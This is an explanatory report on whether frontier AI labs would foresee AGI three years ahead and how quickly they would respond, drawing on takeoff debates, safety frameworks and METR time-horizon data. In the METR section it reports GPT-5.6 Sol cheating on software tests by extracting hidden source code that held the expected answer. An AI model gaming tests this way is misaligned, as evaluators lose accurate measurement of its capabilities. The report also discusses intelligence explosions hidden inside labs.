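# Would frontier AI labs see AGI coming three years ahead, and how fast would they respond?

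## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Several companies have said they intend to build it. Those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

Most AGI forecasts are about when it will arrive. This report asks whether the frontier labs would recognise, three or more years in advance, that they were approaching AGI, and how quickly they would change strategy once the signs appeared. A lab could do well on one question and badly on the other. For example, its scientists could see AGI coming five years out without the lab ever changing its budget.

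Three years matters because many things a lab or a government might want to do take about that long. Computing hardware is the clearest case. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a lab can put better software to work almost at once, while better hardware typically has to wait for "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". So a lab that wants a specially secured computing site for an AGI-level model probably has to start well before the model exists. Training people and making laws are slow too. A doctorate takes several years, and a legislature has to draft and pass a statute before any agency can enforce it. Safety methods are the hardest to schedule, because some of them don't exist yet. OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its internal use of AI, that it does not know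 how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.

Three years is still a round number. Some preparations fit comfortably inside it and others will overrun it.

### Which AGI?

"Three years ahead" means little without a definition of AGI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, traces one early definition to 1997, in writing on international security, and many more have followed. Three current definitions show how much the choice of definition changes the answer.

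OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them a system must master. Because the definition says only "most", a system could arguably meet it while still failing at a large minority of jobs.

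The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, gave a much stricter definition to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system that falls short in even one of these occupations does not qualify, nor does a model that a lab keeps to itself, however capable.

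A narrower milestone is the automation of AI research, which has several levels. OpenAI calls a system a "research intern" if it can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The next level is an automated researcher, which could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision (Fortune, 2026). Clark (2026) uses a stricter definition in *Automating AI Research*, where a system does AI research with no human involvement and could plausibly build its own successor. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect AI to take over this kind of work before most other work: it is almost entirely digital, success is often easy to measure, and the labs have a commercial motive and unrivalled data on how the work is done.

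OpenAI is aiming for its automated researcher by March 2028. If it hits that target, it is already too late for a three-year warning of that milestone, which would have had to come by March 2025. The median LEAP expert, asked to assume that AGI under the panel's definition arrives before 2100, expects it in 2050, so a three-year warning would have to come by 2047.

That comparison overstates how much definitions matter, since one date is a company's target and the other is a panel's forecast. Comparing two definitions within one survey is a cleaner test. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for a similar-sounding milestone, the full automation of labour, was 2116, which is 69 years later. That milestone also requires the economy to put the machines to use.

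Part of the gap comes from forecasters predicting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. For a lab's own decisions, the first stage usually matters most, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it.

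"Transformative AI," a term for the last stage, means AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer it to AGI because AI could have effects on that scale without reaching human-level cognition. A lab watching only for AI with humanlike general abilities might miss transformative AI.

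The narrow milestone also matters because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same faster or with less human involvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems. Discoveries also tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop. For the case where AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues summarize the balance between these two effects with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace holds steady. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates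 for as long as *r* stays there and nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, limits it.

Some labs use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others use it only for AI doing the job fully autonomously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. A lab that announces "progress toward recursive self-improvement" could therefore mean either. In the broader sense, it has been happening for years, as engineers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) ties the prospect of an explosive jump in capability mainly to the autonomous sense.

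### Warning, recognition and response

Suppose AGI arrives on some particular day. Looking back, a historian could mark three earlier moments: the first evidence that could have justified concluding AGI was near, the point at which the lab's decision-makers accepted what it meant, and the point at which a new strategy was actually in force. Warning time runs from the first signal to the arrival of AGI. Recognition delay runs from the signal to acceptance, and response time from acceptance to the new strategy. The lab acts in time only if

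warning time > recognition delay + response time.

In an invented case, the first signal appears 36 months before AGI. Executives spend 18 months doubting it or arguing about it before they accept it. Moving staff, rewriting plans and getting new security to work then takes another 24 months. The new strategy takes effect after 42 months, six months after AGI arrives. If the executives had accepted the signal within nine months, the strategy would have taken effect after 33 months, three months before AGI.

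In the same example, evidence of AGI appeared three years ahead but the lab recognised it only 18 months ahead, so the first half of the question has to distinguish the two. For the lab to recognise AGI three years ahead with the same 18-month delay, the first signal would have to appear four and a half years before arrival. A lab that misses the three-year mark can still act in time if, for example, it has twelve months' notice and the change it needs to make takes six.

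With hindsight, somebody will always find an earlier sign that AGI was coming. Moving the first signal back by a year adds a year to both the warning time and the recognition delay, so the lab is no better off. The outcome depends on how much time is left before AGI arrives once the lab accepts that it is coming. The date of the first signal still matters for distinguishing a lab that ignored the evidence from one that had none.

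The inequality simplifies real cases. Labs can begin some preparations before they are convinced, which Sarma and colleagues compare to defence planners preparing for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. Recognition and response then overlap, and the simple sum is too pessimistic. Recursive self-improvement could make the sum too optimistic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that it would speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to deliberation inside the company. The company would then have less time to make decisions, but its meetings would take as long as before.

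One much-cited candidate for a signal is the time horizon. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as a way of expressing what a model can do in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

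P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do half of everything a professional does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Its human times are therefore closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. The measure also becomes vaguer at longer horizons. METR (2026), a note by one of the original paper's main authors, points out that most months-long human work involves collaboration, which the test tasks do not. This makes it unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

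### What counts as noticing

A lab is not a single mind, and "the lab saw it coming" can describe at least four situations.

One employee may believe AGI is coming. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in May 2026 that he had "reluctantly" come to see at least a 60% chance of AI research with no humans involved by the end of 2028. He said he based this on public information. A personal estimate like this is evidence that someone senior has noticed, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

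Most of a lab's researchers may believe that AGI is coming. Such agreement is harder to reach than it sounds. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

A lab's leaders may plan on AGI coming, and if so, that should show up in budgets, hiring and deadlines. OpenAI's goals for automated research look like this kind of planning. A deadline alone is weak evidence, though, since a company can set one that its leaders privately expect to miss. Outsiders can learn more from the money and computing power the company has committed to meeting it.

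Finally, the company may say it publicly. Public statements are the easiest of the four for outsiders to find, but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Investors and recruits may reward a bold claim, which tempts a company to claim more than it actually plans to do. But Sarma and colleagues expect labs to hesitate to share measurements of how far AI has automated their research, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity.

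Recognition delay ends when a lab's leaders start making plans that assume AGI is coming, because they control the staff and the money. The other kinds of noticing can help date that change. If a staff member believed early, that can show the evidence was already good enough to persuade someone, which helps date the first signal.

### What a lab might do about it

"Fast response" is ambiguous because a lab that accepts that AGI is near can respond in three directions. It can speed up. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that humans were gradually dropping out of the work of improving them, and that this work might be fully automated by the end of the year and no later than 2027. A lab can also redirect staff and computing power to safety. OpenAI argues for a version of this, saying that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Or a lab can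 slow down. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic has said it would slow or temporarily pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

The direction of the response also changes how much time is left. In the invented case above, the lab had 18 months left when its executives accepted the signal. If a rival responds to the same signal by speeding up and brings AGI forward by six months, the lab has 12 months left. A slowdown gives more time, provided that other labs do not make up the lost progress. Moving people to safety work may leave the arrival date unchanged but affect how much is ready by then.

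A lab can also slow some of its work while speeding up other work, which makes its response hard to classify. When OpenAI restricted work on one of its models in August 2026, much of the computing power went to other models, so the restriction did not necessarily slow the company as a whole.

Labs have tried to settle some of these choices in advance through safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to model capabilities. A lab names capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and states what stronger safeguards or decisions are required when a model crosses one. In principle, this could speed up both recognition and response, because executives have already agreed on what counts as a signal and what to do about it. It helps only if the tests detect the capability and the lab follows the policy.

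A framework also gives poor warning of AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, for instance in cyberattack, but none for general intelligence. A model could reach one of these thresholds long before it met any definition of AGI. The capability most closely linked to AGI is doing AI research autonomously, which was one of the key thresholds in Anthropic's policy in versions up to 2025.

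## Arguments for and against visible warning

Researchers disagree about whether a signal that labs could recognise would appear years before AGI. They were already arguing about this well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

### Weaker systems first

*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known case for expecting a warning. "Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Christiano starts from the fact that a worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, so people usually build it first. If it is also nearly as useful, it changes the world first. He therefore expects somebody to have a very powerful AI, and to put it to work, before anyone has an incredibly powerful one.

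Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which he and Yudkowsky later debated in writing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% he uses as the normal rate. People without access to a lab could notice growth that fast. He called this path a "slow takeoff", which is a confusing name because AI has large effects earlier than in a fast takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

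Google DeepMind plans on a related assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. This allows for some surprises, provided that they are rare enough to deal with one at a time, that any sudden gain stays within a narrow skill, and that no model goes from hopeless at a task to reliable in one step. DeepMind reasons that thousands of researchers are working on many separate parts of the problem, and that a breakthrough on one part usually leaves the others limiting overall progress. It also cites a historical search for sudden jumps in technology, which found that such jumps are uncommon, though several were worth more than a century of earlier progress.

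If that is right, a lab can extrapolate from its own trends and build defences before it needs them. But DeepMind assumes continuity relative to inputs such as research effort, which doesn't determine how fast capabilities improve over time. Once AI does expert-level AI research, research effort could surge, and DeepMind sees a significant chance that capabilities would then jump within a short period. DeepMind could therefore have only months to prepare, even if its assumption is correct.

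One estimate of how long a gradual path might last comes from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The model covers the time between AI that can do 20% of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do nearly all of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the median was three years. The gap was about six months under his aggressive assumptions and about 16 years under his conservative ones. A lab that took the 20% mark as its first signal would have three years' warning at the median, less any time it spent doubting or debating the signal.

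Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Christiano that the weaker versions will exist but may not matter. He points out that a nearly self-sustaining nuclear reactor came before the first self-sustaining one, but only by an hour. He also doubts that any company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas reached a tenth of Amazon's value, or that a cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas came a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Even a useful system can run into obstacles unrelated to intelligence. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when most of the delay comes from approval. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until very near the end.

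Yudkowsky and Christiano both appeal to chimpanzees. Chimp brains are built much like human ones, yet chimps have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, which suggests that a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly and should see it rise more steadily. Yudkowsky accepts this point about evolution but thinks the example still shows that small changes with very wide effects exist. He also concedes that today's training methods tend somewhat more towards gradual progress than evolution did.

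Yudkowsky's examples cast more doubt on economic data as a warning sign than on a lab's own evidence, because a lab can test a weaker system in-house without waiting for national accounts. But he also argues that the slightly weaker system may not produce the exciting result that persuades a board to commit money, so a lab could have a precursor without changing its plans.

### Smoke and fire alarms

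In 2017, Yudkowsky made a broader argument that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. It rests on an experiment that the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. The experimenters let white smoke into a room where participants were filling in a questionnaire. According to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, 75% of those who were alone reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, although the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. Of participants who sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10% reported it.

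The groups' 38% reporting rate is worse than it looks. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it about 98% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so each sees only other people looking calm.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people out of a building even though it isn't good evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke under a door is a much better sign. The alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

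He then argues that there will be signs of AGI before it arrives, but nothing that works as a fire alarm. People close to a technology have often thought it was decades away shortly before it worked, as happened with flight and nuclear fission. Progress depends on the few people who know the most, so how hard the problem seems to the average expert is weak evidence of what the leading project can do. Experts' sense of difficulty is also a poor guide because tools improve. In 2017 one graduate student could do in a week roughly what the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier, but frontier researchers always work on what is hard this year, so their work never starts to feel easy.

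Yudkowsky also doubted that most experts had any model behind their forecasts. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named high scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months one had reached about 70%, still below that range but much closer to it.

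Milestones don't settle whether AGI is near either. When a computer won at chess, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. Somebody can always explain a new milestone in the second way. Yudkowsky adds that when leading researchers describe what would convince them that AGI is near, they tend to describe something very close to a finished AGI, such as knowing how to build one with the tools they already have.

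The argument against visible warning contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the signs of AGI will remain ambiguous until very late. The second is that no sign will make it socially safe to behave as though AGI is near. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving the building much more socially acceptable. Yudkowsky offers a way to tell whether uncertainty or social pressure is holding somebody back. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and feels this is too uncertain to act on, can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels easy, uncertainty about AGI was never the obstacle.

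By Yudkowsky's account, a leading lab would have slightly better evidence than everyone else, because that is where the knowledge is. But he thinks confident predictions about timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, so he comes close to ruling out three years' warning. Executives do not need the world's agreement to change their own company's budget, though they may need their board's. They also need less agreement to speed up than to slow down. A lab can decide by itself to buy more computing power, but if it pauses alone, it has to explain to its investors why its rivals have not. If Yudkowsky is right that people wait for permission to act, I would expect this to delay decisions to slow down more than decisions to speed up, though he does not make that distinction.

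However, people learn to obey fire alarms through drills at schools and offices, and a lab could likewise rehearse what its safety framework requires. Rehearsal would not improve the evidence, but it would remove much of the embarrassment. The smoke experiment may also exaggerate how passive people are. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in several countries, in which bystanders usually intervened and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. But a fight is easier to recognise than slowly thickening smoke, and the approach of AGI is probably more like the smoke.

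### The dispute of September 2026

A public argument tested part of Yudkowsky's essay nine years after it appeared. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, crediting OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Hours later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle-like tests of general reasoning, declined to claim that Astra was AGI. TechSpot (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already declared the start of an "AGI era", and that Huang had already announced AGI once that year.

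The response to Jensen Huang's announcement supports Yudkowsky's claim about permission fairly well. Huang, a prominent figure, said plainly that AGI was here, and no common view followed. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors did not care. Huang was a poor alarm in any case, since he sells the hardware. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that he also promised more chips in the announcement.

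But the students in the smoke-filled room all knew what a fire was, while in September 2026 people looking at the same model disagreed about what "AGI" meant. Forrester, a consultancy, complained that Huang never defined AGI and that Marcus had helped write one definition and then argued from a more demanding list. And fear of looking foolish didn't keep people quiet. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, without waiting for agreement that AGI had arrived.

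The episode is less informative about evidence, because the argument was over whether AGI had already arrived, not whether it was three years off. It does make agreement on an early signal seem less likely, since people who cannot agree on whether a current system is AGI will struggle to agree that a weaker one is three years short of it. Christiano's test does not support Huang, because world output was not doubling every four years. Either Astra was not the kind of system Christiano had in mind, or the economic warning he expected did not come first.

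### A missing idea

Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience implies for AI, doubts the assumption, shared by everyone cited so far, that AGI will grow out of something labs already measure. In *Foom and Doom* (2025) ("foom" is slang for an explosive rise in capability), he argues that the human brain proves there is a powerful way of learning that nobody yet knows how to build. People invented science and technology without earlier examples to copy. Language models get much of their ability from imitating human writing, and Byrnes does not expect them to reach AGI.

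He thinks the missing method may be fairly simple, so that a small group could find it. He expects little warning because the two kinds of learning become useful at different stages. A system that imitates people is useful early, because people have already written down how to do things. A system that has to work things out for itself looks like a toy until it can work out roughly what people have, and by then it is close to going further. Weaker versions would exist, as Christiano says, but few people would pay attention to them because they would compare badly with the language models already on sale.

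The idea of a threshold goes back to at least 1959, when I. J. Good speculated that no machine brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size, so the transition would be very short. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a modern version, in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, without gradual progress in between.

DeepMind replies that a change of paradigm is unlikely soon. Most of the researchers and money are in the current approach, and as long as it keeps delivering, few people have much reason to invest in alternatives. DeepMind also sees little evidence of a mature alternative with similar promise. Its forecast covers only about five years, to 2030, and it says it would have to fundamentally rethink its own approach if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

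That is a good argument that a rival method will not arrive soon, but if the big labs put little into alternatives, they are also badly placed to notice when one starts to work. Byrnes's case also depends on timing. If language models reach AGI first, his missing idea may still exist, but it will not have affected how much warning anyone got. If language models stall, the labs' trend lines would flatten and look reassuring, even though they would no longer be a useful guide to how close AGI was.

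### Acceleration inside a lab

A lab might also reach AGI by a familiar route while outsiders see very little. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "silent" intelligence explosion, in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid improvement. AGI then arrives in a world much like the present one. The paper also describes two other paths, one where AI first transforms the economy and one where it first changes how people find information and make decisions.

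The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, as Davidson explained in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He used "AGI" to mean AI that can do all the cognitive work of a lab's researchers. He estimated that software, meaning everything except additional computing power, had produced about half of the previous five years' progress. A lab with AGI could run copies of it on the chips used for training, which would suddenly give the lab a huge supply of research labour. Davidson thinks software progress might then run ten times faster, so that ten years of gains in training efficiency would arrive in one. He compares this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4 within a year.

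Whether such a burst keeps accelerating depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Davidson's example starts with one AI worker that writes three research papers in three months. The papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two workers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two workers also need three months, so the pace is unchanged and *r* is exactly 1. If it takes four papers, they finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though the work got harder. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows down.

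If each doubling in the example kept getting harder in the same proportion, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) would take about eight months in the first case and 29 months in the second. So even on the fading path, a lab could see an enormous change in less than three years. Davidson similarly argues that a temporary burst of tenfold progress would be alarming even if it later died away.

The evidence on whether AI research falls on the accelerating or the fading side is thin. Davidson cites an analysis of image-recognition algorithms in which each doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the one before, which is just on the accelerating side. For computer chess, where the data are best, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports an estimate for *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is on the fading side, but not significantly below 1. Estimates in other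 fields tend to be above 1, but also not by a statistically significant margin.

Davidson takes seriously the objections that training a new model from scratch takes months and that people may insist on approving decisions. He thinks the strongest objection is that AI research depends on large experiments, so a million extra researchers would not help much if they were all waiting for the same computers. He replies that the researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failed ones early, and that some improvements need hardly any computing power. A commenter on the published talk countered that academics and open-source developers far outnumber the staff of the top labs but have made less progress, presumably because they lack the computing power.

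Forethought doubts the silent path for a different reason. Today's systems already look close to being able to transform parts of the economy, and companies can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. It would therefore be odd for AI to become able to run a research lab while leaving everything else mostly unchanged. Forethought does not rule this out, but it does not find the case for focusing on it very robust.

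A silent acceleration would also be hard for outsiders to see. Davidson notes that one lab can roughly estimate how much computing power another will have, but cannot easily see how fast its rival's software is improving. A lab can see its own software progress, and Davidson proposed that labs watch for two signs and pause if either appeared before they had protective measures in place. The first is three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 rate, in under 18 months. The second is AI that can complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks on its own. Davidson expects acceleration to be gradual, which the first sign should catch, and added the second in case it is sudden.

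This is close to the alarm Yudkowsky said nobody had described, with a sign and a response agreed in advance. Davidson does not say how many years would be left once it goes off. The first sign also takes time to confirm, because a lab has to track its progress for a year or more to be sure the pace has doubled.

### Where the disagreements lie

DeepMind and Davidson disagree less than the labels "gradual" and "explosive" suggest. Both expect capability to follow inputs fairly smoothly, and both think automated research could make those inputs increase sharply. Their unresolved disagreement with more relaxed gradualists is over how steeply research gets harder as AI takes it over. The estimates from chess and image recognition cannot settle that.

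Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and Byrnes mainly about whether an incomplete AGI would be worth much. If it would, customers and employers will discover its value before a complete one exists. The commercial success of language models supports Christiano's view, at least for systems of their kind. Byrnes can accept that success and still argue that it is no evidence about a system that learns differently, so he and DeepMind still disagree about where the next large advance will come from.

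Forethought's doubt is based on how quickly different organizations can put a new model to use. A lab can set the model to work on its own research the day it finishes training, while a hospital or a bank takes longer to adopt it. For AGI to arrive without visible warning, AI-driven research inside the lab would have to be much faster than adoption elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's claim about permission is compatible with all of these views. In his debate with Christiano, he cited Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves that everyone could see. Regulators still handled it at their usual pace. Even if Christiano is right and the economy gives years of warning, the people in charge could spend those years arguing about what the warning means.

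## What public trend lines would show three years ahead

If AI progresses gradually towards AGI, as Christiano and DeepMind expect, the progress should show up in measurements. Several organisations publish trend lines that anyone can extrapolate. To get a date from one, a lab has to know how fast the line is rising and what level corresponds to AGI. People most often use METR's time horizon for this, partly because its unit, human working time, is meaningful outside AI.

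### How METR builds the series

METR compares old and new models by the task length at which they succeed half the time. It needs very easy tasks for models like GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph, and very hard ones for newer models. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR therefore combined three collections of tasks. The easiest has 66 single steps that each take a software developer one to 30 seconds. One of the hardest, RE-Bench, consists of research problems on which most human experts can make some progress in eight hours.

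For each task, METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. Attempts of two hours and eight hours average to four hours, not five, so one slow person affects the result less. METR then runs the model six times on every task, checks suspicious successes for cheating, and fits the curve. All this takes at least a week or two.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

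The first five estimates below come from Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the series that METR (2026) released in January. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy B. Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*; he took it from METR's website in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports the last two.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
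|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |
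| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (tested) | 11.3 to over 270 hours | depends on how METR counts cheating |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after it had published the January figures, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

The ranges widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of hard tasks. To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest.

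METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated, and METR doesn't consider either estimate reliable.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more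 open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the best had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

### Three doubling times

In the January release, the horizon doubled about every 196 days (roughly seven months) over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only models since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Many people quote a doubling time of four months, which multiplies it by eight a year.

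Choosing among the trend lines means deciding whether the recent pace of progress will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A lab can increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold while this is a small part of its computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

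The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its old task suite with the new one, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. The new estimates mostly lie within the old ranges of uncertainty, but a revision of that size moves a forecast by months or years. Lee makes a similar point about Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon was double that of the previous leader from two months earlier, but the range was 5 to 66 hours, so nobody can say whether progress sped up or the estimate was high by chance.

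### Working out the warning

Suppose that AGI corresponds to a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Nobody has shown that it does, and the number is only there to make the arithmetic concrete. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then three years before the target it stands at

2,000 hours / 2^(36/*d*).

That is about 57 hours if the doubling time is seven months, about 4 hours if it is four months, and 24 minutes if it is 89 days.

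Faster progress makes the three-year signal weaker, just when a lab needs it most. At the seven-month rate, a lab three years from the same endpoint would already have a model that can do more than a week's work, which its executives could cite as evidence. At the 89-day rate, its model would still fail most half-hour tasks, so the executives would have to take the forecast on trust.

The calculation also works forwards. From 16 hours in March 2026, one working year is about seven doublings away. That takes 49 months at the seven-month rate, 28 months at four months, and 20 months at 89 days. The doubling time might also keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, seven doublings take 21 months. (Taken literally, that pattern fits infinitely many doublings into 40 months, so it has to break down somewhere.)

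The table below gives the months from March 2026 to several other targets. The row for 80% success assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The ratio varies between models, but METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates.

| Target | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling | 4 months, shrinking by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours), 50% success | 24 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
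| One year of work (2,000 hours), 50% success | 49 | 28 | 20 | 21 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours), 80% success | 65 | 37 | 27 | 25 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours), 50% success | 72 | 41 | 30 | 26 |

If the task horizon takes at least a little over five months to double, a lab that looked at the chart in March 2026 still had three years before the trend reached one-year tasks at 50% success. With faster doubling, the three-year mark had already passed. At four months per doubling, it passed in July 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a horizon of 3.6 hours. People argued about whether GPT-5 was a disappointment, and it did not stand out on the chart.

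Requiring 80% success brings the four-month case back to just over three years. Whether a lab is in time could therefore depend on how reliable it thinks an AGI has to be, and further measurement won't settle that because it is a matter of definition.

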